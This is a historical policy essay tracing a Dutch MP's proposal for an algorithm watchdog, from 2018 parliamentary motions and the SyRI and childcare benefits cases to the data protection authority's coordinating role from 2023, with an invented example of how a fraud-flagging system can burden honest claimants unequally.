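# Kees Verhoeven's proposal for a Dutch algorithm watchdog and what became of it

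## 2018 to February 2019: from open algorithms to a proposed watchdog

Dutch politician Kees Verhoeven sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) for the social liberal party Democrats 66 (D66) from June 2010 to March 2021. From 2018 he argued for an algorithm watchdog (*algoritme-waakhond*), a public body that would supervise the algorithms of government and of companies with a large effect on society, and step in where those algorithms harmed people. In this debate, an algorithm meant any set of instructions a computer follows to reach a result, from a short decision tree for awarding a benefit to a system that learns from data. The Netherlands never set up a separate watchdog. Its data protection authority has had a coordinating task on algorithms since January 2023, and government bodies describe their algorithms in a public online register.

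Verhoeven, who was 42 in the summer of 2018, had studied economic geography in Utrecht and worked for the Amsterdam chamber of commerce and an association of small businesses before he entered Parliament. After the 2017 election he spoke for his party, D66, on subjects including privacy and the intelligence services. D66 joined the cabinet that year after ten years out of government, according to its 2021 election programme, *Een nieuw begin*. He was therefore asking for openness from ministers his own party kept in office. His coalition partners, including the conservative liberal VVD and the Christian democratic CDA, did not always vote with him.

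The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), enforces privacy law. In May 2018 it had just become responsible for enforcing the European Union's new privacy regulation, the GDPR, and its budget was already in dispute. Consultants had estimated that it would need an extra 12, 16 or 22 million euros, depending on the scenario. The cabinet gave it 7 million, as an opposition member complained in committee on 30 May (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, 2018).

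Verhoeven's usual example of a closed algorithm was SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the Ministry of Social Affairs used to look for fraud. SyRI compared existing records from the benefits agencies, municipalities, the Tax Administration and the labour inspectorate, and tested any discrepancies against a risk model that the ministry kept secret. Officials had to investigate a discrepancy before anyone could make a decision with legal consequences for the person concerned.

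### The motions of June 2018

In the same committee debate of 30 May, Verhoeven argued that algorithms needed democratic control, meaning a public judgement on whether an algorithm was desirable at all, as well as technical control, meaning a check on how it worked in practice. He wanted public bodies to disclose which data they used, explain how the formula worked and what results it produced, and let someone audit it. He also objected to the cabinet's plan to leave principles such as transparency to a meeting of the ministries' chief information officers. He said ministers should discuss these principles because the House could hold ministers to account.

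A week later, on 6 June, he turned this into two motions. A motion is a request to the government that the House votes on; if adopted, it carries political weight but is not law. The Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*, contains the wording and the exchanges that followed.

Verhoeven, Kathalijne Buitenweg of GroenLinks and Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party signed the general motion, number 117. They asked the government to aim for publication of the workings and source code of algorithms that considerably affect citizens, including information about the datasets. Where weighty reasons ruled out publication, they wanted a technical audit, in which experts would check for unintended discrimination or other harmful effects and the result would be made public. In the SyRI motion, number 118, Verhoeven and Buitenweg asked for both information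 on SyRI's data, algorithms and methods and a published audit.

Jan Middendorp of the VVD said that algorithms that discriminated by skin colour were despicable and that the Netherlands would of course never use them. Buitenweg asked whether he was sure that none were already in use, and he said he hoped so. Verhoeven then asked whether the VVD would help look for unintended discrimination. Middendorp replied that any such discrimination would have to stop, but that it was more important to write algorithms that did not discriminate. The two disagreed in substance, because Verhoeven wanted a check on systems already in use, which good intentions at the design stage cannot replace.

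Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, agreed with openness in principle but objected to the motion's scope. He said the Tax Administration uses formulas and decision trees to sift large numbers of returns, and people acting in bad faith could adapt their returns if they knew the rules. He added that algorithms vary too much, from simple decision trees to artificial intelligence, for one rule to fit them all, and that publishing every one would probably create a very large workload.

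The tax example is a much stronger argument against publishing algorithms than against auditing them. An auditor can examine a secret fraud model without revealing it to taxpayers, and the motion already allowed algorithms to stay secret if they were audited. The objection about workload was harder to answer, because audits also take effort and nobody had defined a "considerable effect". Dekker offered to write a letter on the consequences by the end of September and to see whether some kind of quality test could cover the algorithms that had to stay secret. Verhoeven accepted that algorithms differed too much to be treated alike. His co-signatories nodded, and he agreed to hold back the general motion.

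He made no such promise on SyRI. He said the matter had dragged on for a long time and that at some point he wanted the House to take a position. Dekker had referred the motion to Tamara van Ark, the State Secretary for Social Affairs, who answered two days later in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2018). She advised the House to reject it. Opponents of SyRI had taken the state to court in March, and she thought disclosure outside the proceedings would damage the state's position. For the same reason, she did not want an audit while the case ran. She added that publishing the risk model would let offenders adjust their behaviour, and that SyRI neither predicted individual offences nor made automatic decisions.

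Her objection to the audit thus rested entirely on a lawsuit that the state would lose in 2020. Verhoeven held this motion back too on 12 June, when the vote was due, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens* (2018), so the House voted on neither of his June motions that month.

### What an audit looks for

Van Ark was right that a human investigation came between SyRI's output and any decision. But being investigated is itself a burden, and it can fall more heavily on some people than on others. The following example is invented.

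Suppose 2,000 people in area A and 8,000 in area B claim a benefit, and 2% in each area commit fraud. A system flags 20% of claimants in A and 5% in B for investigation, regardless of guilt.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Fraudsters | 40 | 160 |
| Honest claimants | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| Honest people flagged | 392 | 392 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that an honest person gets flagged | 20% | 5% |

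An honest person in A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in the other area. An auditor who only counts mistakes or compares hit rates will miss this, because in each area the system flags 400 people, of whom 392 are honest and 8 are fraudsters. To see the difference, the auditor has to divide the mistakes by the number of honest people in each area. The system is also no better than chance at finding fraudsters. It catches 16 of the 200 by flagging 800 people, and a random draw of 800 would on average catch just as many.

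Investigators record 8 fraudsters among 2,000 claimants in A and 8 among 8,000 in B, so fraud looks four times as common in A in their files. A new system trained on those files could therefore keep flagging A. To find the true rates, the auditor would have to check a random sample of people the system had not flagged.

The source code alone would not establish any of this, and a claimant could not work it out from their own case. That is a good argument for an auditor with access to all the files, even where a government publishes everything it can.

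### The minister's letter

Dekker's letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Tweede Kamer, 2018), came slightly late, on 9 October 2018. He repeated that government algorithms should be as transparent as possible, then distinguished two kinds of transparency, following a report by the British House of Lords. Technical transparency means publishing source code, data, variables, thresholds and error margins. Explainability means telling people in ordinary language what the algorithm is for, what kind of data it uses and which factors decided the outcome. Dekker thought explainability could be the better choice, because some algorithms weigh thousands of characteristics and a reader of the code would struggle to see which ones mattered.

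He also put some size on the workload. A single large agency might run hundreds or even thousands of simple decision trees, most of them apparently literal translations of laws and policy rules that anyone could already read. Publishing those would add next to nothing. For the rest he listed five drawbacks:

- A demand for explainability could limit how complex, and so how useful, an algorithm may be.
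- Disclosure could expose trade secrets and discourage innovation.
- Training data may contain personal data.
- Fraudsters could learn the thresholds and stay under them.
- Extra duties mean extra work, for simple and complex algorithms alike.

Dutch courts had ruled that when a public body bases a decision wholly or partly on an automated process, the person affected must be able to check the choices, data and assumptions behind it. Dekker took this duty to cover decisions, but not automatically the tools used to estimate risk and choose where to inspect. On that reading, the honest claimant in area A has no general right to know why the investigators came. A freedom of information request was still possible, but the government could refuse it to protect inspections.

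Dekker asked Verhoeven to hold the motion until early 2019 because he wanted to see the results of two working groups first. One was drafting guidelines on making government algorithms intelligible to supervisors and courts, which would cover technical audits, as the motion had asked. The other was looking into possible statutory safeguards for the quality of big data analysis. Dekker's response only partly met the motion, because guidelines on how to audit do not oblige anyone to do so, and he did not promise to publish audit results.

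### The action plan of autumn 2018

On 20 September 2018, before the letter arrived, Verhoeven told the State Secretary for Economic Affairs, Mona Keijzer, that her national digitalisation strategy lacked a chapter on artificial intelligence. He suggested that it cover an algorithm watchdog, a separate budget for AI innovation, support for AI talent, including in ethics and sociology, and a view on competition policy. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2018) records the exchange. Verhoeven did not want laws written around particular technologies. He said Parliament had made that mistake with the cookie law, and that he had been one of the more prominent blunderers. He preferred shared principles, such as equal treatment and non-discrimination, which the House could then use to make concrete choices.

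The watchdog and the AI budget were also the core of an action plan he published that autumn. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, covered the plan in an undated article that mentions an early September warning about automated decisions from the Council of State, the government's legal adviser. The watchdog would check whether algorithms used by central government and municipalities wrongly excluded people. Verhoeven was concerned that fraud detection might subject some groups to more checks because of skin colour, income or sex. D66 wanted to house the watchdog at the AP. The plan also set aside 25 million euros for AI innovation, which would go to start-ups and larger companies through three existing subsidy schemes.

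The AP was an obvious place for the watchdog because it already had authority over most of the personal data that such systems use. But the consultants judged that it was short of money, and its remit was data protection. A system can handle every record lawfully and still treat poor neighbourhoods unfairly.

Verhoeven sought the investment half of the plan in *Motie van het lid Verhoeven* (2018), submitted on 25 September. He asked for a multi-year AI programme paid for out of the extra money for innovation, and pointed to the sums that China, the United States, Germany and France were spending. The House rejected the motion on 13 November. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitalisering* (2018), eight parties voted in favour, including left-wing opposition parties, but Verhoeven's D66 was the only governing party among them.

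### Techvisie 2.0

The fullest version of the proposal came in *Techvisie 2.0*, a D66 policy paper on technology under Verhoeven's name. It dates from 20 February 2019, although its web address contains the year 2020. The paper covers subjects from farming to cyberwar and devotes very little space to the watchdog. It called for a watchdog to supervise how government and companies with a large social impact use algorithms and the datasets beneath them. The watchdog would test the consequences for people and correct them where necessary. The paper also called for algorithms to be tested against the constitution.

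The watchdog's remit now covered companies as well as public bodies, whereas Computable had described its task in terms of government systems. The stress on consequences also matters, because in the invented example the formula may contain nothing objectionable and the harm is visible only in who gets investigated.

Verhoeven's idea of testing algorithms against the constitution was bolder than his one short sentence on it suggests. Article 120 of the Dutch constitution forbids judges to review the constitutionality of acts of Parliament. If most simple government algorithms are literal translations of the law, as Dekker had written, testing one against the constitution comes close to testing the law itself. Verhoeven did not say there how a watchdog should handle that, or whether the watchdog would carry out the test.

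Verhoeven also proposed other safeguards. Citizens who objected to a decision made with an algorithm should always be able to have a human reconsider it. The cabinet should draw up Dutch principles for AI and turn them into concrete requirements, and an AI system should no longer be used if its social drawbacks outweighed its benefits. He wanted the government to enforce explainability, but conceded in a footnote that this is not always possible with machine learning, because it may be unclear why a system reached a particular decision. He thought this should count when judging whether the algorithm was fit for use at all. Dekker had worried, because of the same limitation, that requiring explanations would deprive society of useful systems. Verhoeven was prepared to give up some of those systems, and he proposed more research into AI that can explain its choices.

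*Techvisie 2.0* combines the watchdog with a target of 1,000 AI students and 500 million euros of research money a year by 2022, twenty times the sum in the autumn plan. Verhoeven agreed with the think tank DenkWerk that a country has to be among the leaders in AI to set its own course and guard ethical limits, and he called it an illusion that Europe could be an ethical leader without investing. He also wrote that if politicians failed to deal with the harms, the public would lose trust in technology and stop supporting funding for it. He argued that clear limits would let AI develop faster and in the right direction, but he offered no evidence for this and acknowledged that critics of regulation feared the opposite. He also complained that the House had recently rejected a D66 proposal to invest 25 million euros in AI. He may have meant the November vote, though that motion named no sum.

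Verhoeven described the watchdog only in outline. He did not say whether "correct where necessary" meant overturning one person's decision, ordering changes to an algorithm or shutting a system down, or whether the watchdog could demand source code and data from an unwilling ministry or company. He named no sanctions, although the same list of new bodies included a proposed European supervisor of digital companies with access "under the bonnet" and the power to impose sanctions. He set no budget for the watchdog and no threshold for a company's social impact. The entry no longer mentioned housing the watchdog at the AP. Elsewhere in the paper, he listed the many inspectorates, regulators and advisory bodies that already dealt with digital matters. He called their number unavoidable and not necessarily a problem, though he saw value in joining forces and coordinating better. In a motion later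 that year, Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019) left it to the government to work out a proposal for supervision.

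## 2019 to March 2021: Parliament asks for oversight and official advice opposes a new regulator

In May 2019 the public broadcaster NOS reported that Dutch public bodies were using predictive algorithms on a large scale. The algorithms were used to look for fraud and crime, and to estimate how likely a student was to drop out or what care a person would need, according to NL Times' *Coalition party wants to regulate facial recognition, smart algorithms*. Verhoeven complained that the algorithms were proliferating and that nobody tracked them centrally. On 29 May he and Harry van der Molen of the CDA, another governing party, raised the matter with the cabinet.

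Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019), in *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen*, asked for a guideline for algorithms that could have far-reaching consequences for citizens' rights. It was to include at least an impact analysis of both the dataset and the algorithm, and provisions on disclosure. They also asked for a proposal for supervising the government's use of algorithms, including the datasets. Including the datasets had a practical purpose because, as in the invented benefits example, nobody can tell from the formula alone that the files behind it are skewed.

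The motion was more modest than the proposal in *Techvisie 2.0*, whose watchdog would have covered companies too, and it did not ask for a new body. Verhoeven went further in the press. Computable reported that he wanted a supervisor who could sometimes say "no, the risk of discrimination is too great here". That supervisor would need the power to forbid something, but the motion left the cabinet free to propose a weaker one. Verhoeven added that he did not oppose algorithms, but that nobody was asking whether their use was justified.

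The House adopted the motion on 18 June. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid* (2019), ten parties holding 110 of the 150 seats voted in favour: the SP, PvdA, GroenLinks, the Party for the Animals, DENK, 50PLUS, D66, the SGP, the CDA and the PVV. The coalition split, with D66 and the CDA in favour and the VVD and the ChristenUnie against. Dekker, the minister who would have to respond to much of the motion, belonged to the VVD.

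A columnist in Computable objected that algorithms are meant to sort people, so that an organisation can treat each group differently. The column also offers, perhaps jokingly, an example of discrimination that seems to work: if customs officers at Schiphol check only dark-skinned passengers, every smuggler they catch will have dark skin. But that example shows why somebody should check, because searching only one group produces results that seem to justify the search, as happened with the investigators' files in area A. Verhoeven did not object to sorting people by relevant differences. The columnist's second objection, that a watchdog could never examine every algorithm, is harder to dismiss, since any supervisor would have to choose which ones to examine.

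### Middendorp's alternative

Jan Middendorp of the VVD submitted his own plan, *Menselijke grip op algoritmen* ("Human grip on algorithms"), on the same day as the motion (Middendorp, 2019). He borrowed from risk management in the financial sector and from companies' annual reports. Organisations would report on their high-risk algorithms, the possible risks to people, their internal controls and the algorithms' results. Outside parties, such as accountants, would check on them. A public algorithm supervisor would run the reporting system and spread knowledge within government, and intervention would be a last resort.

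He opposed vetting all algorithms in advance. He wrote that there were too many, that their number was growing fast, and that a learning system can change its own rules after approval. He also opposed a general duty to publish source code, for much the same reasons as Dekker. Existing supervisors would keep their responsibilities.

The VVD voted against a proposal for supervision while one of its own members, Middendorp, was proposing a supervisor. The two proposals differed mainly in how the supervisor would learn of a problem. His supervisor would start from reports written by the organisations it supervised. The benefits agency in the invented example could truthfully report the same number of mistakes in both areas, and the unequal treatment would stay hidden.

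D66 made a related criticism in the written questions printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2019). The party called the lack of attention to data a major omission, because outdated or one-sided data can lead to discrimination even if the algorithm itself is sound. This was slightly unfair, as Middendorp did mention the data that algorithms use, but he left datasets off his list of things to report. D66 also asked what would happen to organisations that did not cooperate, and why Middendorp had not chosen a single independent authority.

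The CDA and GroenLinks asked whether the AP was not already doing this job. The SP asked whether the AP had enough money for it, and how the small organisation Middendorp had in mind could supervise an endless number of algorithms. The CDA also doubted his claim that a plan with a new supervisor in it would cost nothing.

### The cabinet's answer

On 8 October 2019 the cabinet sent the House three letters on AI. Kajsa Ollongren, the Minister of the Interior and a member of D66, wrote in one of them, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2019), that the cabinet's plans partly met the motion. She thought it was too early to judge whether audits and standards worked, let alone to make them compulsory. Two of her colleagues would investigate whether existing supervisors were equipped to oversee algorithms and whether there were blind spots.

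Dekker attached guidelines for public bodies to another of the letters. These came closest to meeting the motion's first request, but the motion was not solely responsible for them, since he had already told Verhoeven in 2018 that a working group was drafting guidelines. According to a later cabinet letter of 20 April 2020, which the Tweede Kamer published, they contained rules on awareness of risks, explainability, accountability and whether others could check the algorithm, plus a framework for informing the general public. As a starting point, public bodies should not use algorithms too complex to be reasonably explained. This brought Dekker closer to Verhoeven's position, as in 2018 he had worried that a demand for explanations would limit how useful algorithms could be.

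Ministries and the association of municipalities tried out the guidelines, which were not law. The cabinet said it wanted to work towards safeguards that could go into legislation. In April 2020, almost a year after the House had asked for an impact assessment for algorithms, the cabinet was still planning to develop one.

### The Hooghiemstra study

In response to the motion's second request, the Ministry of the Interior hired the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners. The researchers had eight weeks, from 30 September to 25 November 2019. Frissen, van Eck and Drouen (2019), in *Onderzoek Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen door de overheid*, asked how far the law provided a basis for supervising government algorithms, how far supervisors were doing so, and what policy should follow. They analysed the law, interviewed supervisors, academics and the city of Amsterdam, and held a session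 with public bodies, ministries, the Court of Audit and the human rights institute. Because time was short, they looked mainly at central government.

They studied the AP, the Court of Audit, the government's internal audit service, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the National Ombudsman and the state inspectorates. They found no legal gaps in what these organisations could supervise. Government uses algorithms to do its work, so whoever supervises the work can also examine the algorithms. They also found the powers of investigation sufficient, even where a private company had built the system and wanted to protect its intellectual property. Some interviewees said that refusing access could itself be grounds for a negative verdict.

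But none of these organisations investigated government algorithms systematically. The researchers called the effort "rather rudimentary". Most supervisors were still exploring the subject and working out how to approach it. The internal audit service was testing a method, and the Court of Audit had published a study of learning algorithms at the Tax Administration. The human rights institute and the ombudsman lacked the people or facilities to analyse a system themselves. The justice inspectorate said it would need extra money. Several organisations struggled to hire specialists on government salaries, although the AP, the Court of Audit and the audit service did have data experts. The researchers found no national platform on which supervisors regularly shared what they knew.

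Frissen and colleagues advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. They thought that judging an algorithm required knowledge of the field in which government used it, which the existing supervisors had. But those supervisors had little experience with algorithms, so the researchers advised the government to reconsider after two years. They also recommended a legal duty of care for public bodies that use algorithms, impact assessments beforehand and periodic external audits.

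The second finding gives this advice some support. If supervisors do not use the powers they have, more powers may not help, and a new regulator would have had to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. But the finding also counts against relying on the existing supervisors. Six kinds of organisation could examine algorithms and hardly any did, partly because they had other duties and limited budgets. A body with no other duties would not have had to choose between algorithms and other work. None of the study's three main questions was about whether such a body would cost more than strengthening the existing supervisors. The evidence was a reasonable basis for waiting two years only if somebody used that time to give the existing supervisors more people and money.

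The finding about legal powers is also narrower than it sounds. Supervisors can have full access to an algorithm and still lack the power to forbid its use. The ombudsman's recommendations are not binding, and the Court of Audit cannot order a ministry to switch off a system. Verhoeven wanted a watchdog that could forbid the use of an algorithm.

In its letter of April 2020, the cabinet followed the advice and wrote that a new supervisor would overlap and compete with existing ones, particularly the AP. It promised to talk to the supervisors about more structural oversight and closer cooperation, and to explore regular audits by the internal audit service. It preferred European rules for companies and warned that a separate Dutch supervisor might conflict with the free movement of personal data within the EU. The House had requested a duty to report far-reaching algorithms in a motion of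 September 2019, but the cabinet preferred an impact assessment.

Other experts gave similar advice. At a parliamentary round table on 17 February 2020, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2020), Van Zwol of the Council of State said that the legal framework for digital technology was not watertight. This does not contradict the consultants, who had asked whether supervisors had enough powers, not whether the rules were complete. Van Zwol was hesitant about creating a new institution, because most data in algorithms can be traced to a person and the AP already supervises personal data. He suggested that existing bodies first consider difficult questions together, as the highest courts do to keep their case law consistent. Ronald Leenes, a professor at Tilburg University, thought an algorithm supervisor would be a good idea, but as a function shared by several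 bodies, with the AP at the centre.

### A call for a halt and the SyRI judgment

Verhoeven did not want to wait for all this, and in November 2019 he called for rules on the government's use of far-reaching algorithms and facial recognition, and for a ban on their use until those rules existed. He told NOS that there had been no public debate about such systems. He wanted the rules to cover SyRI, but said his concerns went beyond it. NL Times reported that he saw no sign of the police linking facial recognition to street cameras, and wanted to set limits before they did.

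Public bodies could normally use a system until a supervisor or a court objected, and few supervisors were checking. A halt would have reversed that order. But a ban on "far-reaching" algorithms needs a definition of the term, the same difficulty that "considerable effect" had caused in 2018. A broad definition could have stopped useful systems along with harmful ones.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives, because SyRI was not transparent enough and outsiders could not verify how it worked. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods. The judges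 saw a risk that it would link poor or immigrant residents with fraud, and without access to the risk model they could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. The state did not appeal.

The judgment supported Verhoeven's SyRI motion of June 2018, although it did not forbid risk profiling in general or find that SyRI had actually discriminated. State Secretary Van Ark had opposed the motion partly to protect the state's position in this case, but secrecy about SyRI became one of the main reasons the state lost. The judgment is weaker evidence for a new regulator, since it came from an existing court applying an existing treaty. However, the lawsuit took almost two years and required a group of organisations willing to bring it.

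### The childcare benefits scandal

The benefits scandal did far more damage. For years the Tax Administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay their childcare benefit in full, often over small errors. Many ended up deep in debt. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and on 15 January 2021 the cabinet resigned over the scandal.

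Algorithms caused part of this. The benefits office used a learning model that gave applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the AP found that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as one of its indicators, and judged the office's processing of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. But officials also chose groups of parents to investigate without the model, and the ruinous repayments came from a harsh reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. An algorithm watchdog might have spotted the nationality indicator years earlier, but it would have had no obvious power over the repayment rule.

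The affair partly supports both sides of the argument about a new regulator. The AP uncovered discrimination by an algorithm using its existing powers, as Frissen and colleagues would have predicted. But it did so only after the model had been in use for years and journalists and members of Parliament had exposed the wider scandal. That fits their other finding, that supervisors were not routinely looking at algorithms.

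### The watchdog in committee, December 2020

On 10 December 2020, a week before the parliamentary committee published its findings, Verhoeven asked the cabinet why the algorithm watchdog was making so little progress. The Tweede Kamer's record of this committee debate contains his fullest exchange with Dekker on the subject. Verhoeven said the past year had shown how often government itself broke the law. His examples included SyRI, police experiments with algorithms and the Tax Administration's fraud-signalling system. He also said the probation service had tried to predict reoffending by postcode.

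Dekker began with the benefits of AI, such as earlier detection of cancer and help in searching for child abuse images. Verhoeven called this a false contrast. He said he wanted those benefits too, but was talking about innocent people whom the government accused because of a group profile. Dekker replied that the government had also broken the law before the age of data, and that algorithms were already subject to privacy and administrative law. He promised to report in early 2021 on whether the guidelines worked and which might have to become law. Ministries were also working on a human rights assessment for algorithms, and the European Commission was preparing rules.

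Dekker said that the cabinet did not see the added value of the watchdog "for the time being". Supervision was divided by subject, so the AP dealt with personal data and the financial markets authority with financial data, whatever technique an organisation used to process them. He asked whether the AP would be left with only the processing done on paper if a separate body took over every algorithm.

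This was a good argument against a regulator with exclusive control of all algorithms. It was less convincing against the body Verhoeven had described in 2019, which would test how algorithms affect people, because several supervisors can examine the same system for different reasons. The consultants had found that this already happened and saw nothing wrong with it. Dekker's question about what law a watchdog would apply was harder to answer. Verhoeven pointed to European guidelines and existing Dutch methods of control, but these were not a set of legal standards that a regulator could enforce.

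Van der Molen worried that if everyone was responsible, nobody would be. As an example, Verhoeven said that when a parliamentary committee on the digital future asked six supervisors which of them supervised algorithms, four thought they did. He called government algorithms doubly invisible because he did not know where they were or how they worked.

He also offered a smaller alternative, a bureau for testing algorithms in advance, modelled on the office that reviews large government IT projects. When asked, Dekker said he saw possibilities in building on such existing instruments. He did not rule out a watchdog later, but expected that getting a clearer view of the legal framework and its blind spots would take another one or two years. Middendorp, whose own note the House had still not formally debated, said a framework of supervision was still needed even if a watchdog was rejected. An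 official working group was to deliver its first results before the March 2021 elections.

The cabinet's case was weak on funding. Dekker relied on the AP as the existing supervisor, but told the committee only that he was trying to keep its staffing at the current level. A later cabinet could decide whether to spend more. Verhoeven warned that the AP would remain very thinly staffed if it had to take on algorithms as well, though he gave Dekker some credit for his efforts on staffing. A year after the consultants reported, the cabinet still could not promise the AP any growth.

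D66's *Digital Agenda 2020–2030* repeated the complaint that the AP lacked staff and money, and called for an "Algorithm Authority". The agenda probably dates from the winter of 2020–21, because it cites a motion for a joint study by four supervisors. Verhoeven told the committee on 10 December that the House had requested such a study two weeks earlier, although without a formal motion because of the pandemic. The new name suggested a regulator with more formal standing than a watchdog. But the AP's shortages were no better a reason to create a second authority than to give the AP more money and let it do the job, as D66 itself had proposed in 2018.

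## 2021 to 2026: the data protection authority becomes the algorithm supervisor

Verhoeven left Parliament after the election of March 2021. On 15 December that year, the four parties that had governed since 2017, the VVD, D66, the CDA and the ChristenUnie, agreed to form another cabinet. In their coalition agreement, they promised checks on algorithms for "transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness" and an algorithm supervisor to oversee the checks. Dekker had resisted this a year before. The parties assigned the money to the AP, where D66 had wanted to house its watchdog in 2018.

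Coalition talks are private, and the agreement doesn't show which party asked for which sentence. D66 is the obvious candidate because it had called for an Algorithm Authority the winter before, but the CDA's Van der Molen had co-signed Verhoeven's 2019 motion, and Middendorp of the VVD had proposed a supervisor of his own. The closest match in wording is a 2021 motion by Stephan van Baarle of DENK, an opposition party, on checking algorithms for the same three things and strengthening the "algorithm watchdog function" of existing supervisors. That wording comes from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), a design note for the new supervisor in which Alexandra van Huffelen, the D66 State Secretary for Digitalisation, summarised the motion. She may have borrowed the agreement's words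 for her summary, so the match is only a hint.

Her ministry had also asked the consultancy Privacy Company for advice. Nas and Ouburg (2022), in *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, called the new supervisor a direct result of the uproar over the childcare benefits scandal, which had led to many motions. Neither they nor Van Huffelen traced it to a motion by Verhoeven, but they and she both referred to papers from the parliamentary file on Middendorp's note and drew on the 2019 study by Frissen and colleagues, which Verhoeven's motion with Van der Molen had prompted. That study is the clearest documented link between Verhoeven and the new supervisor, although it had advised against creating a separate one.

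### Four options for a million euros

The new supervisor would have 1 million euros in 2023. Nas and Ouburg estimated that this would pay for about six and a half people. They counted at least 22 supervisors that already dealt with algorithms, plus seven other bodies, such as the Court of Audit, that did related work. Nas, the lead author, had worked at the AP for twelve years, and the AP commented on drafts. The two consultants worked mainly from documents and meetings and did not interview the supervisors' staff.

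They set out four options for the first year. In all four, the new unit would support the existing supervisors. The options differed in what else the unit would do.

| Option | What the unit would do in 2023 | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Analyse reports that other supervisors receive and help them write joint guidance | The public would see little of it |
| Complaints desk | Take questions and complaints, if need be anonymously, and pass them on | It would take up nearly all the staff, and people rarely know that an algorithm caused their problem |
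| Training | Develop a course for supervisors' staff and arrange internships | Results would take years, with no time left for analysis |
| Public database | Publish anonymised cases and explanations of the rules on a new website | The database would be incomplete at first, and government IT projects tend to run over budget |

The complaints desk was the only option that would have started from the people affected by algorithms. Even so, Nas and Ouburg did not want it to settle individual complaints. The GDPR required the AP to do that, and the work had used up any capacity it was given and left people waiting for years. Their more basic objection was that claimants, as in the invented benefits example, cannot see from their own case that others face far fewer investigations. A complaints desk would therefore miss that kind of unfairness, at least until public bodies told people when they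 were using an algorithm.

The consultants expected that the money would not visibly improve the supervision of algorithms in the first year, whichever option the ministry chose.

The ministry tested the options in four sessions in late November 2022 with people from supervisory bodies, ministries, universities, civil society groups and companies. The participants preferred the first option. Many of them thought that no single body could supervise all algorithms, because judging the risks in a hospital or a bank requires knowledge of that sector. They saw little use for an expensive new database or for a complaints desk, which would add to what they called the jungle of counters. They also advised the ministry to manage expectations. Some participants worked for supervisors that could lose influence to a strong new one, so their preference is not neutral evidence. But it agrees with what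 Frissen and colleagues had found in 2019, and a staff of six or seven could hardly have taken over the work of 22 organisations.

### What the new unit does

Van Huffelen followed this advice on 22 December 2022, ten days before the unit was due to start. The design note set three goals for the unit.

The unit looks for risks that cut across sectors. It collects reports from other supervisors, interest groups and researchers and searches them for patterns, with special attention to discrimination, arbitrariness and a lack of transparency. If it finds a problem, a supervisor with power in that field can open an investigation. The unit can also pass its findings to the ministries that make the rules.

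The unit also brings the other supervisors together. It was meant to build on existing working groups, organise meetings, and look for areas that no supervisor covers. Its third goal is shared guidance. Several supervisors may apply different laws to the same system, and a small municipality or a start-up needs to know what all of them expect. The unit can prompt the supervisors to explain their rules jointly, or collect existing explanations in one place.

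At the AP the unit became the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, the directorate for the coordination of algorithms. Its role was limited to coordination, because Van Huffelen left the powers of all existing supervisors unchanged and gave the unit none of its own. She did extend its scope to the whole of society, including companies, as Verhoeven had wanted in *Techvisie 2.0*. In other respects the design resembles Middendorp's 2019 plan. Verhoeven wanted a watchdog that would correct algorithms where necessary, but the unit can only alert others who might do so.

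Nas and Ouburg thought the unit would need at least investigative powers to do its own research. Dutch administrative law has standard powers that let a supervisor demand information, inspect and copy records, and oblige people to cooperate. The ministry could have added these to the Dutch act implementing the GDPR, but they would then have applied only within privacy law, and the unit's field was wider. The consultants did not recommend separate enforcement powers, because a Dutch bill would take so long that the AI Act might overtake it. Van Huffelen promised to look into new legislation during 2023, with the AI Act as the starting point.

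Nas and Ouburg also wanted the algorithm supervisor to use such powers to look for missing information, for example when a public body probably used high-risk algorithms but had published nothing about them. Supervisors tend to examine the organisations that report on themselves, because those are the ones they know about. An evaluation of the Dutch privacy act had just found that the AP devoted a relatively large share of its enforcement capacity to data leaks that organisations had reported themselves. Nas and Ouburg proposed starting with social security and education, where people have little choice about whether an algorithm assesses them. Searching for missing information would have addressed the main weakness of Middendorp's plan, its reliance on self-reporting, but it would also have taken a lot of staff time and was planned for 2024 or later.

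### Two roles and two budgets

The AP took on its new task in addition to enforcing the GDPR, which applies to any algorithm that processes personal data. As GDPR enforcer, it can investigate, impose fines and ban the processing. The cabinet gave it extra money for this role too, from a programme of improvements that followed the parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal.

| Millions of euros | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | From 2026 |
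|---|---|---|---|---|
| New coordinating unit | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Extra privacy enforcement on algorithms | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.61 |

In the first year, the AP received more than twice as much money for enforcing existing rules on algorithms as for its new role. This made sense because the enforcement staff could use powers they already had. The enforcement funding also addressed part of Verhoeven's December 2020 complaint about the AP's staffing.

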